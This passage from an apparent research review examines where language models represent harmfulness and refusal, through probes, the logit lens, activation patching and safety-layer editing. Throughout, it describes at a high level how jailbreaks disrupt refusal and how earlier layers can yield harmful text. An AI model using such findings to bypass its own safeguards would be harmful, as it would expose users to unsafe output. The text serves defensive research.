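Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, asked a similar question about harmful requests. They took malicious questions from AdvBench and two other collections, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write ordinary ones for comparison. They trained two simple classifiers, a linear one and a neural network with 100 hidden neurons, on the state at the last token of each prompt. The language models they studied came from five families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

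Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than chance. After one layer, accuracy approached 80%, and after a few more it exceeded 95%. Base models gave about the same results as their chat versions, so the difference between the two kinds of request is present before any refusal training. The work on OLMo supports this, since the amount of information about toxicity was already close to its final level after 100,000 steps of pretraining.

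Zhou and colleagues infer that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining. The results support the narrower claim that the states of base models differ between these two sets of prompts. The sets come from different sources and differ in topic and vocabulary as well as harmfulness, so a classifier could do well by detecting words about bombs and fraud.

In a chat format, every prompt ends with the same token, so before the first layer the embedding at that position is identical for all prompts. No classifier could separate them there, even one that would overfit at later layers. The chance-level accuracy that Zhou and colleagues report before the first layer therefore doesn't rule out overfitting, although they take it as evidence against it.

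Harmless requests that sound dangerous would make a harder test. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared ordinary requests with harmless ones that models wrongly refuse. It interprets low classifier accuracy in certain layers as a sign that the model has trouble telling the two kinds of request apart.

In a three-way test on chat models, the linear classifier also distinguished jailbreak prompts from normal and malicious ones, with 99% accuracy by layer 5 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, where guessing would give 33%. This suggests that jailbreaks do not work by making harmful requests indistinguishable from normal ones in the early layers. However, the jailbreak prompts came from three automated methods with recognisable styles, such as strings of near-gibberish or stories within stories, so the classifier could have learned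 to detect those styles without detecting harm. A stronger test would train it only on plain harmful and harmless requests, then check whether it classifies jailbreaks as harmful.

### How middle layers connect harm to refusal

If base models already separate harmful requests from normal ones, refusal training must add something else. Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to look for it. In chat models, layers 16 to 24 of 32 mostly decoded to negative words such as "sorry" and "unsafe" on harmful requests, and to positive words such as "glad" on normal ones. Later layers turned these into the first word of a refusal or an answer. In base models, both kinds of request decoded to the same neutral words, such as "answer".

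To measure how uniform the middle layers are, they took the top k tokens of the lens reading for each of N harmful prompts. If f(t) is the number of prompts for which token t makes that list, the consistency of a layer is

C(ℓ) = (1/k) × sum over the k most frequent tokens of f(t)/N

Suppose k = 5, there are 100 prompts, and the five most frequent tokens appear in 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 of the lists. The consistency is then 0.70. A model that responds to every harmful request with the same few words scores close to 1.

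Across seven chat models, consistency in the middle layers correlated at −0.81 with the success rate of jailbreaks and at −0.52 with the success rate of plain harmful requests. Again, most of the pattern comes from the difference between two groups of models. Three Llama models had high consistency (0.54 to 0.81) and jailbreak success rates below 5%, while the four Vicuna and Mistral models had low consistency (0.25 to 0.48) and rates of 48% to 73%. Within the second group, the models with higher consistency were no safer. The measure also does not account for what the words mean, so a layer that always decoded to "answer" would score as highly as one that always decoded to "sorry".

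An intervention by Zhou and colleagues gives more direct support. Just as the model chose its first word, they replaced the hidden state in a late-middle layer at the last position of a harmful prompt with the corresponding state from a harmless prompt. Harmful answers became more common in all seven models, rising from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7B but only from 0% to 2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The swap shows that the first word depends on this state and often determines what follows. It can't show that the missing part was a link between harm and refusal, because it replaces everything in the state, and the harmless prompt's state itself makes "Sure" more likely. The small effect in Llama-2 suggests that this model can recover, since the harmful request is still present at all the other positions, where later layers can access it.

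Zhou and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks leave the recognition of harm in the early layers intact but disrupt its connection to refusal in the middle layers. This is consistent with Weng and colleagues, who found that some jailbreaks weaken the push towards refusal more than the recognition of harm. It fits less well with Zhao and colleagues' similarity measurements, in which jailbreak prompts and refused prompts separated only in the late layers.

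### Why similarity curves show a later start

The work on over-refusal also measured the cosine similarity between states at every layer, both for pairs of ordinary instructions and for ordinary instructions paired with jailbreak prompts. Similarity was the same for both kinds of pair in the lower layers and differed only in higher ones. The paper concludes that lower layers "cannot identify malicious content", which seems to contradict classifiers that reach 95% after a few layers.

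Cosine similarity, however, compares whole vectors, while a classifier can use one small part of them. Suppose harmless requests have states near (10, −0.2) at an early layer and harmful ones near (10, 0.2). Their cosine similarity is 0.999, and ordinary variation between topics would hide the difference. A linear classifier can still separate them perfectly by checking the sign of the second number. If the second numbers become −6 and 6 at a later layer, the similarity falls to 0.47 and a gap appears in the plot.

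A similarity curve therefore shows where a difference becomes large compared with the rest of the state, which may be many layers after the difference first appears. Zhou and colleagues had the same problem with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions. It did not separate harmful from normal requests in the lower layers, although their classifiers did.

A difference that a classifier can detect may still be too small for later layers to act on. The language model may need to enlarge it before it can refuse, as the toy model does at layer 2. Neither method can show whether the language model needs this step.

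### Layers that refusals depend on

Researchers have to change a model to find out what its refusals depend on. Zhao and colleagues removed single layers or blocks of consecutive layers and checked whether the shortened model still refused 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. In all four models they tested, the layers whose removal led to harmful answers were mostly early ones. They call these safety layers and report that almost none of the later layers contribute to the defence.

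In the toy model, layer 3 writes "Sorry", but removing layer 1 also ends refusals because the mark never appears. An early safety layer may likewise supply information that refusals need without itself making a refusal word more likely. It may also help the model understand the prompt more generally. Zhao and colleagues note that some early layers are crucial for this, and a model that misunderstands a request may not recognise that it is harmful.

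The claim about later layers is weaker, because Weng and colleagues found that late MLP blocks contribute most of the direct push towards refusal in instruction-tuned models. The two findings are compatible if several late blocks contribute to the output "Sorry" and the model still refuses when some of them are removed. A removal test reveals a layer's role only if the remaining layers can't make up for it and the model still gives a readable answer. Removing enough late layers to eliminate the push towards refusal might make the model produce nonsense, which would not count as a harmful answer.

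The search procedure could also favour early layers. For each request, Zhao and colleagues removed progressively more layers until the model gave a harmful answer, then counted every layer in the removed block. The count therefore includes layers that only lie beside an important one.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2025) uses the same term for a small block of consecutive layers in the middle of the network. According to *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), Li and colleagues first compare internal states for harmful and ordinary requests to find the range of layers where cosine similarity begins to distinguish them. To set the exact boundaries, they then scale the weights of candidate layers and observe how this changes over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

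Over-refusal is a sensitive measure for this purpose. A well-trained chat model refuses nearly every blatantly harmful request, so a modest change to its weights may not visibly affect those refusals. Its responses to borderline requests are easier to change in either direction. But over-refusal measures how readily a model refuses, which is different from how well it recognises harm. Scaling up a layer that makes "Sorry" more likely on every prompt would also increase over-refusal.

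"Early" and "middle" may both be right, because deleting a layer tests whether the model can still refuse without it, while scaling a layer tests whether its strength affects borderline decisions. Li and colleagues' method also starts from cosine similarity, which tends to miss early differences, so their initial range could exclude an early layer that first marks a request as harmful, even if that layer is essential.

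More recent work casts doubt on the idea of a single block. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) examined harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into many features that researchers can try to label. Features at layer 11 mostly concerned harmful intent and deception, while those at layer 15 covered safety policy violations more broadly. The paper concludes that safety information is spread over several complementary layers.

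A whole layer may also be too coarse a unit. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports that the neurons safety depends on hold less than 1% of a model's parameters and are mostly in the attention blocks. If so, most of what a "safety layer" does is unrelated to safety.

### Choosing the layer with the greatest distance

DINM, an editing method from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, uses another definition of a toxic layer. For each adversarial prompt, it takes one safe response and one unsafe response, runs both through the model and compares their states after every layer. The toxic layer is the one where they lie furthest apart:

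toxic layer = the ℓ with the largest ‖h_safe(ℓ) − h_unsafe(ℓ)‖

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two vectors. Unlike the toxic scores based on lens readings, this rule needs no list of unsafe words, which is an advantage when harmful content is written in polite language.

However, the rule measures separation, and its formula gives the same result if you swap the safe and unsafe responses. It therefore can't distinguish a layer that promotes harm from one that detects or opposes it. For the two requests in the toy model, it would select layer 3, where the distance reaches 4.2, even though that is the layer that produces the refusal.

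The two responses also differ in tone, topic and sentence structure as well as safety, and all of these differences contribute to the distance. In Wang and colleagues' data, the safe response is an apology and an explanation for refusing, while the unsafe one may begin a list of steps. A control with two harmless responses, one an apology and the other a list of instructions, would show how much of the separation comes from style.

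Vector length is another problem, because layers keep adding to the residual stream and its vectors can get longer with depth. For example, each later layer might double two states that start as (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| State for the safe response | State for the unsafe response | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.4 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2.8 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 5.7 | 0 |

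The rule would pick the last layer because the vectors grow longer in later layers, even though those layers add no new information about safety and the final normalisation would undo the growth before the model produced a word. Dividing the distance between the two vectors by their average length would remove this bias.

DINM chose late layers. On 1,350 test cases, it selected the last of Mistral-7B's 32 layers every time. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it selected the 29th layer in 1,147 cases, the 30th in 182 and the 32nd in 21. Wang and colleagues suggest that different kinds of harmful prompt trigger toxicity in the same region of the network, but a rule that favours long vectors would also select the same region for every kind of prompt.

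Length can't fully explain the result, because a steady increase would have made the distance largest at the last layer in Llama-2 as well. Instead, the distance falls after the 29th layer in most cases, possibly because the final layers mainly predict the next token, which may be similar in the two responses even when their overall content differs. Wang and colleagues call their method of locating toxicity "relatively simple" and say that more robust methods are needed.

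### Harmful text from earlier layers

The rules for finding toxic layers treat late layers as the likely source of harm, but in Llama-2-13B-Chat, late layers seem to prevent harmful output on some prompts. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Who's asking?* that decoding from earlier layers could produce harmful text when the full model's answer was safe. They conclude that safety training adds safeguards at particular layers and leaves harmful content in the hidden states of earlier layers.

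The size of the effect depends on how successes are counted. The unmodified model responded to 39% of the disguised harmful requests in the test set, and the best single earlier layer responded to 40%. The figure rose to 55% only when a request counted as successful if any of about a dozen layers produced a response, and part of that increase could come from the extra attempts. The scoring was also lenient, because a reply only had to show willingness to answer.

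Ghandeharioun and colleagues take the difference between 40% and 55% as evidence that safeguards in different layers stop different requests. That would fit the complementary features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and help explain why no single layer accounts for all refusals. One could test this interpretation against the simpler explanation by giving the full model a dozen attempts with small random disturbances and counting its successes in the same way.

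A similar pattern might explain why the toxic score of the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat spiked at layers 21 to 24 although the model refused. But Zhou and colleagues, who included the same model, report mostly negative words in roughly those layers. Both findings can be correct if words like "sure" gained some probability while "sorry" remained more likely. In that case, the model would already have favoured a refusal at the layers where the toxic score spiked, and the last layers would have had little to reverse.

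## Testing whether a layer causes unsafe output

A reading from a lens or a probe does not show that a layer causes unsafe output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that a state can carry information by coincidence without the model using it. To test for cause, researchers have to change the layer, leave the rest of the model alone and see whether the output changes. Two studies from 2026 did this across whole models. One traced harmful output to late MLP blocks, but some of its numbers are impossible under its own definition. The other found that the places where toxicity is easiest to detect can be poor places to reduce it.

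### Removing, subtracting and replacing

The simplest test is to remove a component by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and then running the rest of the model as usual. This removes the component's whole contribution, including any part unrelated to harm, just as Waldis and colleagues did when they skipped layers.

Removing a component can also understate its importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that do little until a researcher disables another head, then perform its function. In one set of measurements they cite, this compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 3 to the logit of "Sorry" would lower the logit by only about 1.

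Subtracting a direction is more selective. The researcher picks a direction d in the residual stream, such as one that separates toxic from harmless text, and changes a state h to h − αd, where α sets the strength. Lee and colleagues did this at the last layer of GPT-2 medium, so the test could not show which component had added the toxic content.

The direction that best detects a property may work poorly for changing behaviour. In three model families, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found angles of 78 to 83 degrees between the detection direction and the one that changes behaviour. An angle of 90 degrees would mean the two are unrelated. Moving a model's state along the detection direction therefore moves it only 12 to 20% as far along the other. The paper studied how models handle facts they are unsure of, so the angle could be different for harmful content.

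Replacing an activation, usually called activation patching, is more specific still. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model. The first run processes one prompt and saves the activations. The second processes a similar prompt with a different answer. The third repeats the second but overwrites one activation with the one saved from the first run. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the activation carries some of the difference between the prompts. Whatever the prompts have in common stays in place. The prompts should have the same number of tokens so that each saved activation has a matching position.

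The choice of prompts affects the result. Zhang and Nanda used this method to look for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL. The peak effect was two to five times higher when they made the second prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embedding than when they replaced the subject with a similar one. They suspect that the noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

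The result also depends on which run supplies the activation. Suppose a model has two late blocks and either one is enough to make it refuse. Overwriting one block's activation with its activation from a harmless run changes nothing, because the other block still produces the refusal, so both look unimportant. Copying either block's activation from a refusing run into a complying run makes the model refuse, which shows that both matter. If the model needs both blocks to refuse, overwriting either one stops the refusal, but copying only one into a complying run doesn't produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first procedure as a test of what is necessary and the second as a test of what is sufficient. Zhao and colleagues' layer removals tested only what is necessary.

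### The indirect effect

Vig and colleagues borrowed their measure from the study of medical treatments. A drug may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug's effect through the aspirin is called the indirect effect. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin.

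They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. That change is the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man". To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the text but set the neuron to the value it has after "man", then measured how much the ratio changed.

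Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied the idea to harmful requests. They run a model on a harmful prompt and on a harmless one, then run the harmful prompt again with component M replaced by its harmless-run version. The indirect effect is

IE(M) = ‖P(harmful) − P(harmless)‖ − ‖P(harmful, M replaced) − P(harmless)‖

Each P is the probability distribution over the next token. The double bars here stand for the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the vocabulary, and this sum lies between 0 and 2. A positive effect means the replacement brought the output closer to the harmless run's output.

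The three-layer toy model from the previous section has only two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". On a harmful request, layer 1 sets a mark, layer 2 triples it and layer 3 adds it to the logit of "Sorry". The final logits are 3 for "Sorry" and 1 for "Sure", so the model refuses with a probability of 0.88. On a harmless request, the logits are 0 and 1, so the probability of "Sorry" is 0.27. Each token's probability differs by 0.61 between the two requests, which gives a total distance of 1.22. The table shows the effect of replacing what one layer adds.

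| Replaced addition | Logits of "Sorry" and "Sure" | Probability of "Sorry" | Distance from the harmless run | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 1 | 0.88 | 1.22 | – |
| Layer 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Layer 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Layer 3 | 0 and 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.22 |

The indirect effects add up to 3.2, although the total difference is 1.22, because an effect that passes through several components in a chain is counted at each one. Indirect effects therefore can't be read as shares of a total.

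All three effects are positive, even though every layer in this model pushes it towards refusal. The formula measures movement towards the harmless run, in which the model complies, so a positive effect can come from a component that prevents harmful output.

### Late MLP blocks in six models

Ganguli and Moraffah studied six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, some instruction-tuned. They took their prompts from a modified version of AdvBench, in which a language model had changed a few keywords in each harmful request to create a harmless version. For example, "Write a tutorial on how to make an bomb" became "Write a tutorial on how to make a book".

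In all six models, replacing whole layers had a near-zero effect in the middle of the network, a positive effect in the late layers and a negative effect in the last layer. The positive effect covered more layers in larger models and formed a narrow spike in smaller ones.

They then replaced the output of single blocks. Most attention blocks had effects near zero, but those in the first and last layers had negative effects. Late MLP blocks had positive effects of about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only about 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B. The MLP block in the last layer had a negative effect. They concluded that harmful output arises in late MLP blocks and that the last layer acts as a gate.

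Ganguli and Moraffah also looked for the neurons responsible by replacing small slices of the MLP output, down to two numbers at a time. The average effects were on the order of 0.0001, and most models had no statistically significant peak in the late layers. They take this as a sign that a few neurons control harmful output. But the averages would also be tiny if thousands of neurons each contributed a little, and only the spread of effects across slices could distinguish the two cases.

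Their test of positions in the prompt found the largest effects in the final quarter of the tokens, especially in late layers. They suggest that phrases near the end, such as "in a video game", may make a harmful request seem harmless. A simpler explanation is that a model computes its next token from the state at the last position, so replacing that state in a late layer will have a large effect for almost any pair of prompts with different answers.

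### A check that the layer results fail

Ganguli and Moraffah define the whole-layer test as replacing the hidden states at every position. The later layers then receive nothing from the harmful prompt, so the output must match that of the harmless run exactly. This makes the second distance in the formula zero, and the indirect effect equals the distance between the two unmodified runs, regardless of the layer. In the toy model, replacing the whole state after layer 1, 2 or 3 always gives an indirect effect of 1.22.

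Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that, in the standard design that Llama and Qwen models use, the next-token distribution depends only on the full set of residual states at any one layer, not on how those states came about. In experiments on six models with up to 4 billion parameters, including the smallest Qwen2.5, they also replaced the states at every layer, and the KL divergence from the expected output was zero each time.

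A correct whole-layer test therefore produces a flat line. It can't give values near zero in the middle and larger ones later, and it can't give a negative value anywhere. Ganguli and Moraffah's detailed results for the bomb and book prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show how far the numbers are from that:

| Layer, counted from 0 | Top token before replacement | Top token after replacement | Reported indirect effect |
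|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | "calor" | Full stop and line break | 0.11 |
| 22 | "calor" | "shelter" | 0.26 |
| 24 | "calor" | "shelter" | 0.13 |
| 27 (the last) | "calor" | "shell" | −0.08 |

All four effects should be the same, and so should all four tokens in the third column, because each should be the model's top token for the book prompt.

Several mistakes could produce such numbers. The program may have replaced only some of the positions, or the paired prompts may have had different numbers of tokens, so that the states did not line up. It may have saved the last state after the final normalisation and put it back before that step, which would normalise it twice. Or it may have moved activations from one layer to another. The captions could suggest this, because they describe attention blocks "when utilized in layer" 0.

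Other researchers use the last layer to catch this sort of error. *Refit the Probe* (2026) replaced the final block's output at the position where the model reads its answer and recovered 100% of the difference between two runs. The architecture guarantees that result, so only the values from one layer earlier, 97.5% on one task and 98.4% on another, are informative. Pettyjohn and colleagues ran a similar check in their work on multi-step questions and reproduced the other prompt's output to within half a percent.

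The MLP results don't have to form a flat line, because replacing one block's output leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged. They can also be negative. The late MLP effects could therefore be real, but they are also unreliable if the same error affected those runs.

### Harm, refusal or a change of topic

Even if the MLP numbers are right, they may not identify what causes harmful output. An instruction-tuned model usually refuses to explain how to make a bomb but agrees to explain how to make a book. Replacing activations from the bomb prompt with those from the book prompt moves the model from refusing towards complying. Zhou and colleagues made a similar replacement in seven chat models, and harmful answers became more common in all of them.

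A positive effect in a late MLP block would then mean that the block contributes to refusal. This would fit Weng and colleagues' finding that late MLP blocks in instruction-tuned models push towards refusal on harmful prompts. Ganguli and Moraffah describe late MLP blocks as the main drivers of harmful compliance, but in their conclusion they place the refusal signals in the same blocks. The top tokens in their example do not show whether these blocks promote refusal or compliance, since neither "calor" nor "shelter" is a refusal or the start of an answer.

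The prompt pairs create another problem, because a replacement traces every difference between two prompts, including those unrelated to harmfulness. "Bomb" and "book" also differ in topic, in the verbs and materials associated with them, and in the words likely to appear in an answer. Other pairs compare firearms with computers, or a bomb with a cake. A late MLP block that helps the model write about books instead of explosives would have a positive effect even if it had no role in safety.

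Some pairs in the dataset are better matched. In one, the harmful prompt asks for a script that can "exploit" software vulnerabilities and the harmless prompt asks for a script that can "identify" them, so the topic stays nearly the same. A control could also pair two harmless prompts, such as cake and book, and pair two harmful prompts on different topics. If late MLP blocks had the same effect on cake and book as on bomb and book, the effect would have little to do with harm. This control would be especially useful for the base models, which have had no refusal training.

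Ganguli and Moraffah also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with AdaSteer, a defence that adjusts internal states while the model runs. The mean indirect effect over all layers fell from 0.0119 to 0.0007. They interpret this drop as evidence that the defence makes the model resistant to internal disturbance. But the indirect effect can never exceed the distance between the two unmodified runs, and the formula does not divide by that distance. If the defended model started its answers to both prompts more similarly, the effect would shrink for that reason alone.

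### A steering defence and the need for random controls

Ganguli and Moraffah used their results to build a defence. They added a vector to the residual stream at the three layers with the strongest effects, intended to push the state towards a "harmless" representation. Another language model judged the outputs. The defence improved by about 4% on the modified AdvBench prompts, and the model could still respond to harmless prompts.

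They report no comparison with three random layers or with a random vector. Without one, we can't conclude from the 4% that the chosen layers matter, because many changes to a model's states will make it slightly more or less likely to refuse. The direction of the change is also puzzling. If the vector makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest the model should refuse less often.

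Strong steering in late layers can also degrade a model's output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models to switch languages, for instance from Chinese to English, in 20 combinations of model and direction. When the steering was strong enough, late layers failed in some way in all 20, and the final layer was clearly worse than its neighbours in 12. Close to 100% of the text could be in the desired language even when the model was already starting to repeat itself. Repetitive text, like gibberish, would score well on a safety test.

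Random controls also have limits, as Wang and Veitch (2025) found in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They repeated a well-known experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to select the 16 heads whose activity best separated true from false answers. Adding a "truthful" vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This would usually count as strong evidence that the 16 selected heads play a special role in truthfulness.

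They then searched for the best edit at each set of heads by training it on pairs of true and false answers, with a method similar to DPO. The best edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the attention output weights across the whole model, but so did the best edits at the random heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were just as effective, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

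The original edit favoured the chosen heads because the researchers used the same statistics to choose the heads and to build the vector. At heads where the probe performed poorly, the vector was mostly noise. If editing a located component works no better than editing random ones, that is therefore good evidence against the location method, but if it works better, the reason may only be that the edit was better made. This result concerns truthfulness in one model from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment for toxic layers.

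### Where toxicity shows and where it can be reduced

Pettyjohn and colleagues' toxicity audit includes random controls and covers more kinds of component. They had already used lenses to rank attention heads by the number of toxic words decoded from each head's output on 200 toxic comments. They then changed the heads and measured the toxicity of the text with Toxic-BERT, an automatic classifier.

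With the recommended lens, the top five heads in Llama-3-8B accounted for about 35% of all the toxic words found. The figure was 31% to 35% when the researchers retrained the lens from other random starts, but only 16% to 20% with the other lenses. The researchers then set 15 heads to zero while the model continued 100 toxic prompts. The table compares several ways of choosing those heads.

| Basis for choosing the 15 heads | Change in toxicity | Perplexity |
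|---|---|---|
| No heads removed | – | 9.7 |
| Recommended trained lens | −16.7% | 9.9 |
| Simpler low-rank lens | +0.4% | 9.8 |
| Full tuned lens | −0.8% | 9.8 |
| Logit lens | −7.3% | 10.1 |
| Random (average of three draws) | +5.2% | 9.8 |

Removing the heads that the recommended lens flagged reduced toxic output clearly more than removing random heads, and did little damage to the model's general ability. This is causal evidence that some of those heads contribute to toxic output. But the two other trained lenses shared three of the recommended lens's top five heads, including the strongest, and removing their 15 heads had almost no effect, so the strongest head alone can't account for the reduction. Each result except the one for random heads comes from a single run, and Pettyjohn and colleagues warn that differences of a few points are within the noise.

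The lens also improves results only slightly on GPT-2. At a 10% increase in perplexity, subtracting a toxic direction at the selected heads reduced toxicity by 25.0% with heads chosen using the recommended lens, 23.2% with the full tuned lens and 18.8% with a method that uses no lens.

The largest part of the audit compared six types of site in each layer, including the inputs and outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and the residual stream. For each type, Pettyjohn and colleagues chose the sites with the strongest toxic readings, subtracted a toxic direction there, and looked for the best result that kept perplexity within 10% of normal.

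In the 8B model, MLP outputs had the weakest toxic readings of the six types, but subtracting the direction there reduced toxicity the most, by 34%. The residual stream at the end of the layer gave the second-largest reduction, 27%. The original method, which changed only attention heads, achieved about 11%. MLP inputs had strong toxic readings, but subtracting the direction there made the output more toxic. Across the six types, the rankings by toxic reading and by reduction had a correlation of −0.43.

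That correlation is weak evidence by itself and does not show that weak readings predict good targets. With only six items, two unrelated rankings would show a correlation at least that far from zero about 42% of the time. The more solid findings are that the reading did not identify the best target and that changing one of the places with strong readings was harmful.

The structure of a layer may partly explain this. An MLP block's input is a copy of the residual stream, so it contains toxic content from all the earlier layers. Changing the copy affects only what this block computes, because the original stays in the stream. A change to the block's output enters the stream, so every later layer receives it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because attention inputs are also copies of the stream, and they were the best target on GPT-2.

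On GPT-2, subtracting the direction at attention inputs removed 2.2 times as much toxicity as the method that changed only heads. The same choice had almost no effect on the 8B model, so the best target on the small model did not carry over to the larger one.

The evidence was weaker still in Llama-3.3-70B, where the top five heads accounted for only about 10% of the toxic words. Removing the 15 flagged heads lowered toxicity by 4.1%, compared with 0.5% for removing 15 random heads. The test used only 40 prompts, and Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that removing the flagged heads worked no better than removing random ones. They think the toxic signal is spread across too many heads for removal to work.

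Another reason could be that 15 heads make up 1.5% of the heads in the 8B model but only 0.3% of the 5,120 heads in the 70B model. A fairer test would compare removing about 75 flagged heads from the 70B model with removing 75 random ones. Pettyjohn and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the 70B result is based on observation, not an intervention.

The whole audit depends on a list of toxic words, which captures swearwords and open insults better than veiled threats or polite contempt, so an attention head that supports those subtler forms would get a low count. The comparison of component types also used lenses from an earlier training run than the rest of the study, although Pettyjohn and colleagues say that earlier versions supported the same broad conclusions.

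### The same mismatch for facts

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar gap between locating and editing factual knowledge. The study used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that the model knew, such as the country a university is in. For each fact, the researchers added noise to the subject's name, restored the original MLP activations a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. This is activation patching with a noisy prompt as the second run.

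They then edited the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a false answer and compared, fact by fact, the edit's success with the effect of restoring activations at that layer. The effect of restoring activations was a poor guide to where edits would work. Its correlation with edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for this editing method, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the effect of restoring activations raised that only to 94.8%.

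Those percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. The method succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so the patching results had little variation to explain. But they found much the same with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The patching results never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation, and they explained the most when the edit had to work on the same noisy input as the patching test.

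Hase and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different things. Patching shows where a fact passes through the network on a given prompt, while editing shows where a change can override it, which is possible at many layers. They tested only short factual statements in two models with at most 6 billion parameters, so their numbers may not apply to toxicity or refusal. Still, Pettyjohn and colleagues found a similar mismatch for MLP outputs.

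Steering experiments on other behaviours show similar mismatches. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) added vectors that make a model perform simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and checked whether the logit lens could read the answers. In ten of 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked although the lens could not read the answer, and only three showed the reverse. In one Llama base model, a vector added at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the capital was among the lens's top ten tokens in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer.

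*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that steering multimodal models worked best at a layer where the state already contained the relevant information and enough layers remained to amplify a change. Probes reached their highest accuracy at a later layer, and the lens's top word stabilized later still. A formula based on these two conditions predicted the best steering layer exactly in a Qwen model and to within one layer in Phi-4, but it failed for MiniCPM, where steering peaked later than predicted. If refusals follow the same order, "Sure" becomes the top token only after the layer where steering is most effective.

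## Editing the layers that were found

If a few layers produce a model's harmful answers, changing only those layers should make it safer and leave its other abilities mostly intact. Three defences from 2024 and 2025 take this approach, and their developers all report success, but the defences edit different layers. DINM changes one layer, usually near the end of the network, and Layer-AdvPatcher changes two late layers. LED retrains earlier layers and leaves the late ones unchanged. Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact in a model is little help in choosing where to edit it, and the same might be true of harmful answers.

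### Why edit only a few layers?

The main argument for DINM over fine-tuning is that it should have fewer side effects. Fine-tuning a whole model can change any of its weights, including those that matter for unrelated tasks, whereas DINM changes a single matrix. In Mistral-7B, that matrix has about 59 million entries, less than 1% of the model. Wang and colleagues compared DINM with DPO on their own safety data. Mistral-7B-v0.1 originally answered 51% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 43% after DINM and 6% after DPO. The large drop after DPO probably reflects poorly chosen training settings, because DPO lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score by only five points, slightly more than DINM did.

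The other argument for editing only the located layers is that it takes less memory and computation. A training program has to store gradients only for the weights it changes. If those weights are near the end of the network, it can also stop early as it works backwards through the layers. Wang and colleagues measured lower memory use for DINM than for DPO or ordinary fine-tuning.

LED gains much less from this because it edits early layers, so each correction has to travel back through most of the network. *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) timed several defences on Vicuna-7B with one graphics card. LED took 6.2 hours, while LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, took 1.5 hours.

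### DINM: one layer and one example

DINM starts from one harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer, and picks the layer where the internal states for the two answers lie furthest apart. It then adjusts that layer's MLP output weights, the matrix that holds all of the layer's value vectors, in ten steps of gradient descent. The loss is

loss = 0.1 × [ −log P(safe answer | harmful prompt) ] + KL( edited model ‖ original model )

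The first term falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. The KL term penalises any difference between the two models' predictions on one ordinary request. DINM also ends every request with a reminder that the model should give the correct answer if the request is reasonable.

For each of 1,350 test cases, Wang and colleagues edited a fresh copy of the model and tested it on other harmful prompts. The share of safe responses rose from 44% to 87% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47% to 97% in Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model. An edit based on one kind of harm, such as offensive language, also protected against the other eight kinds.

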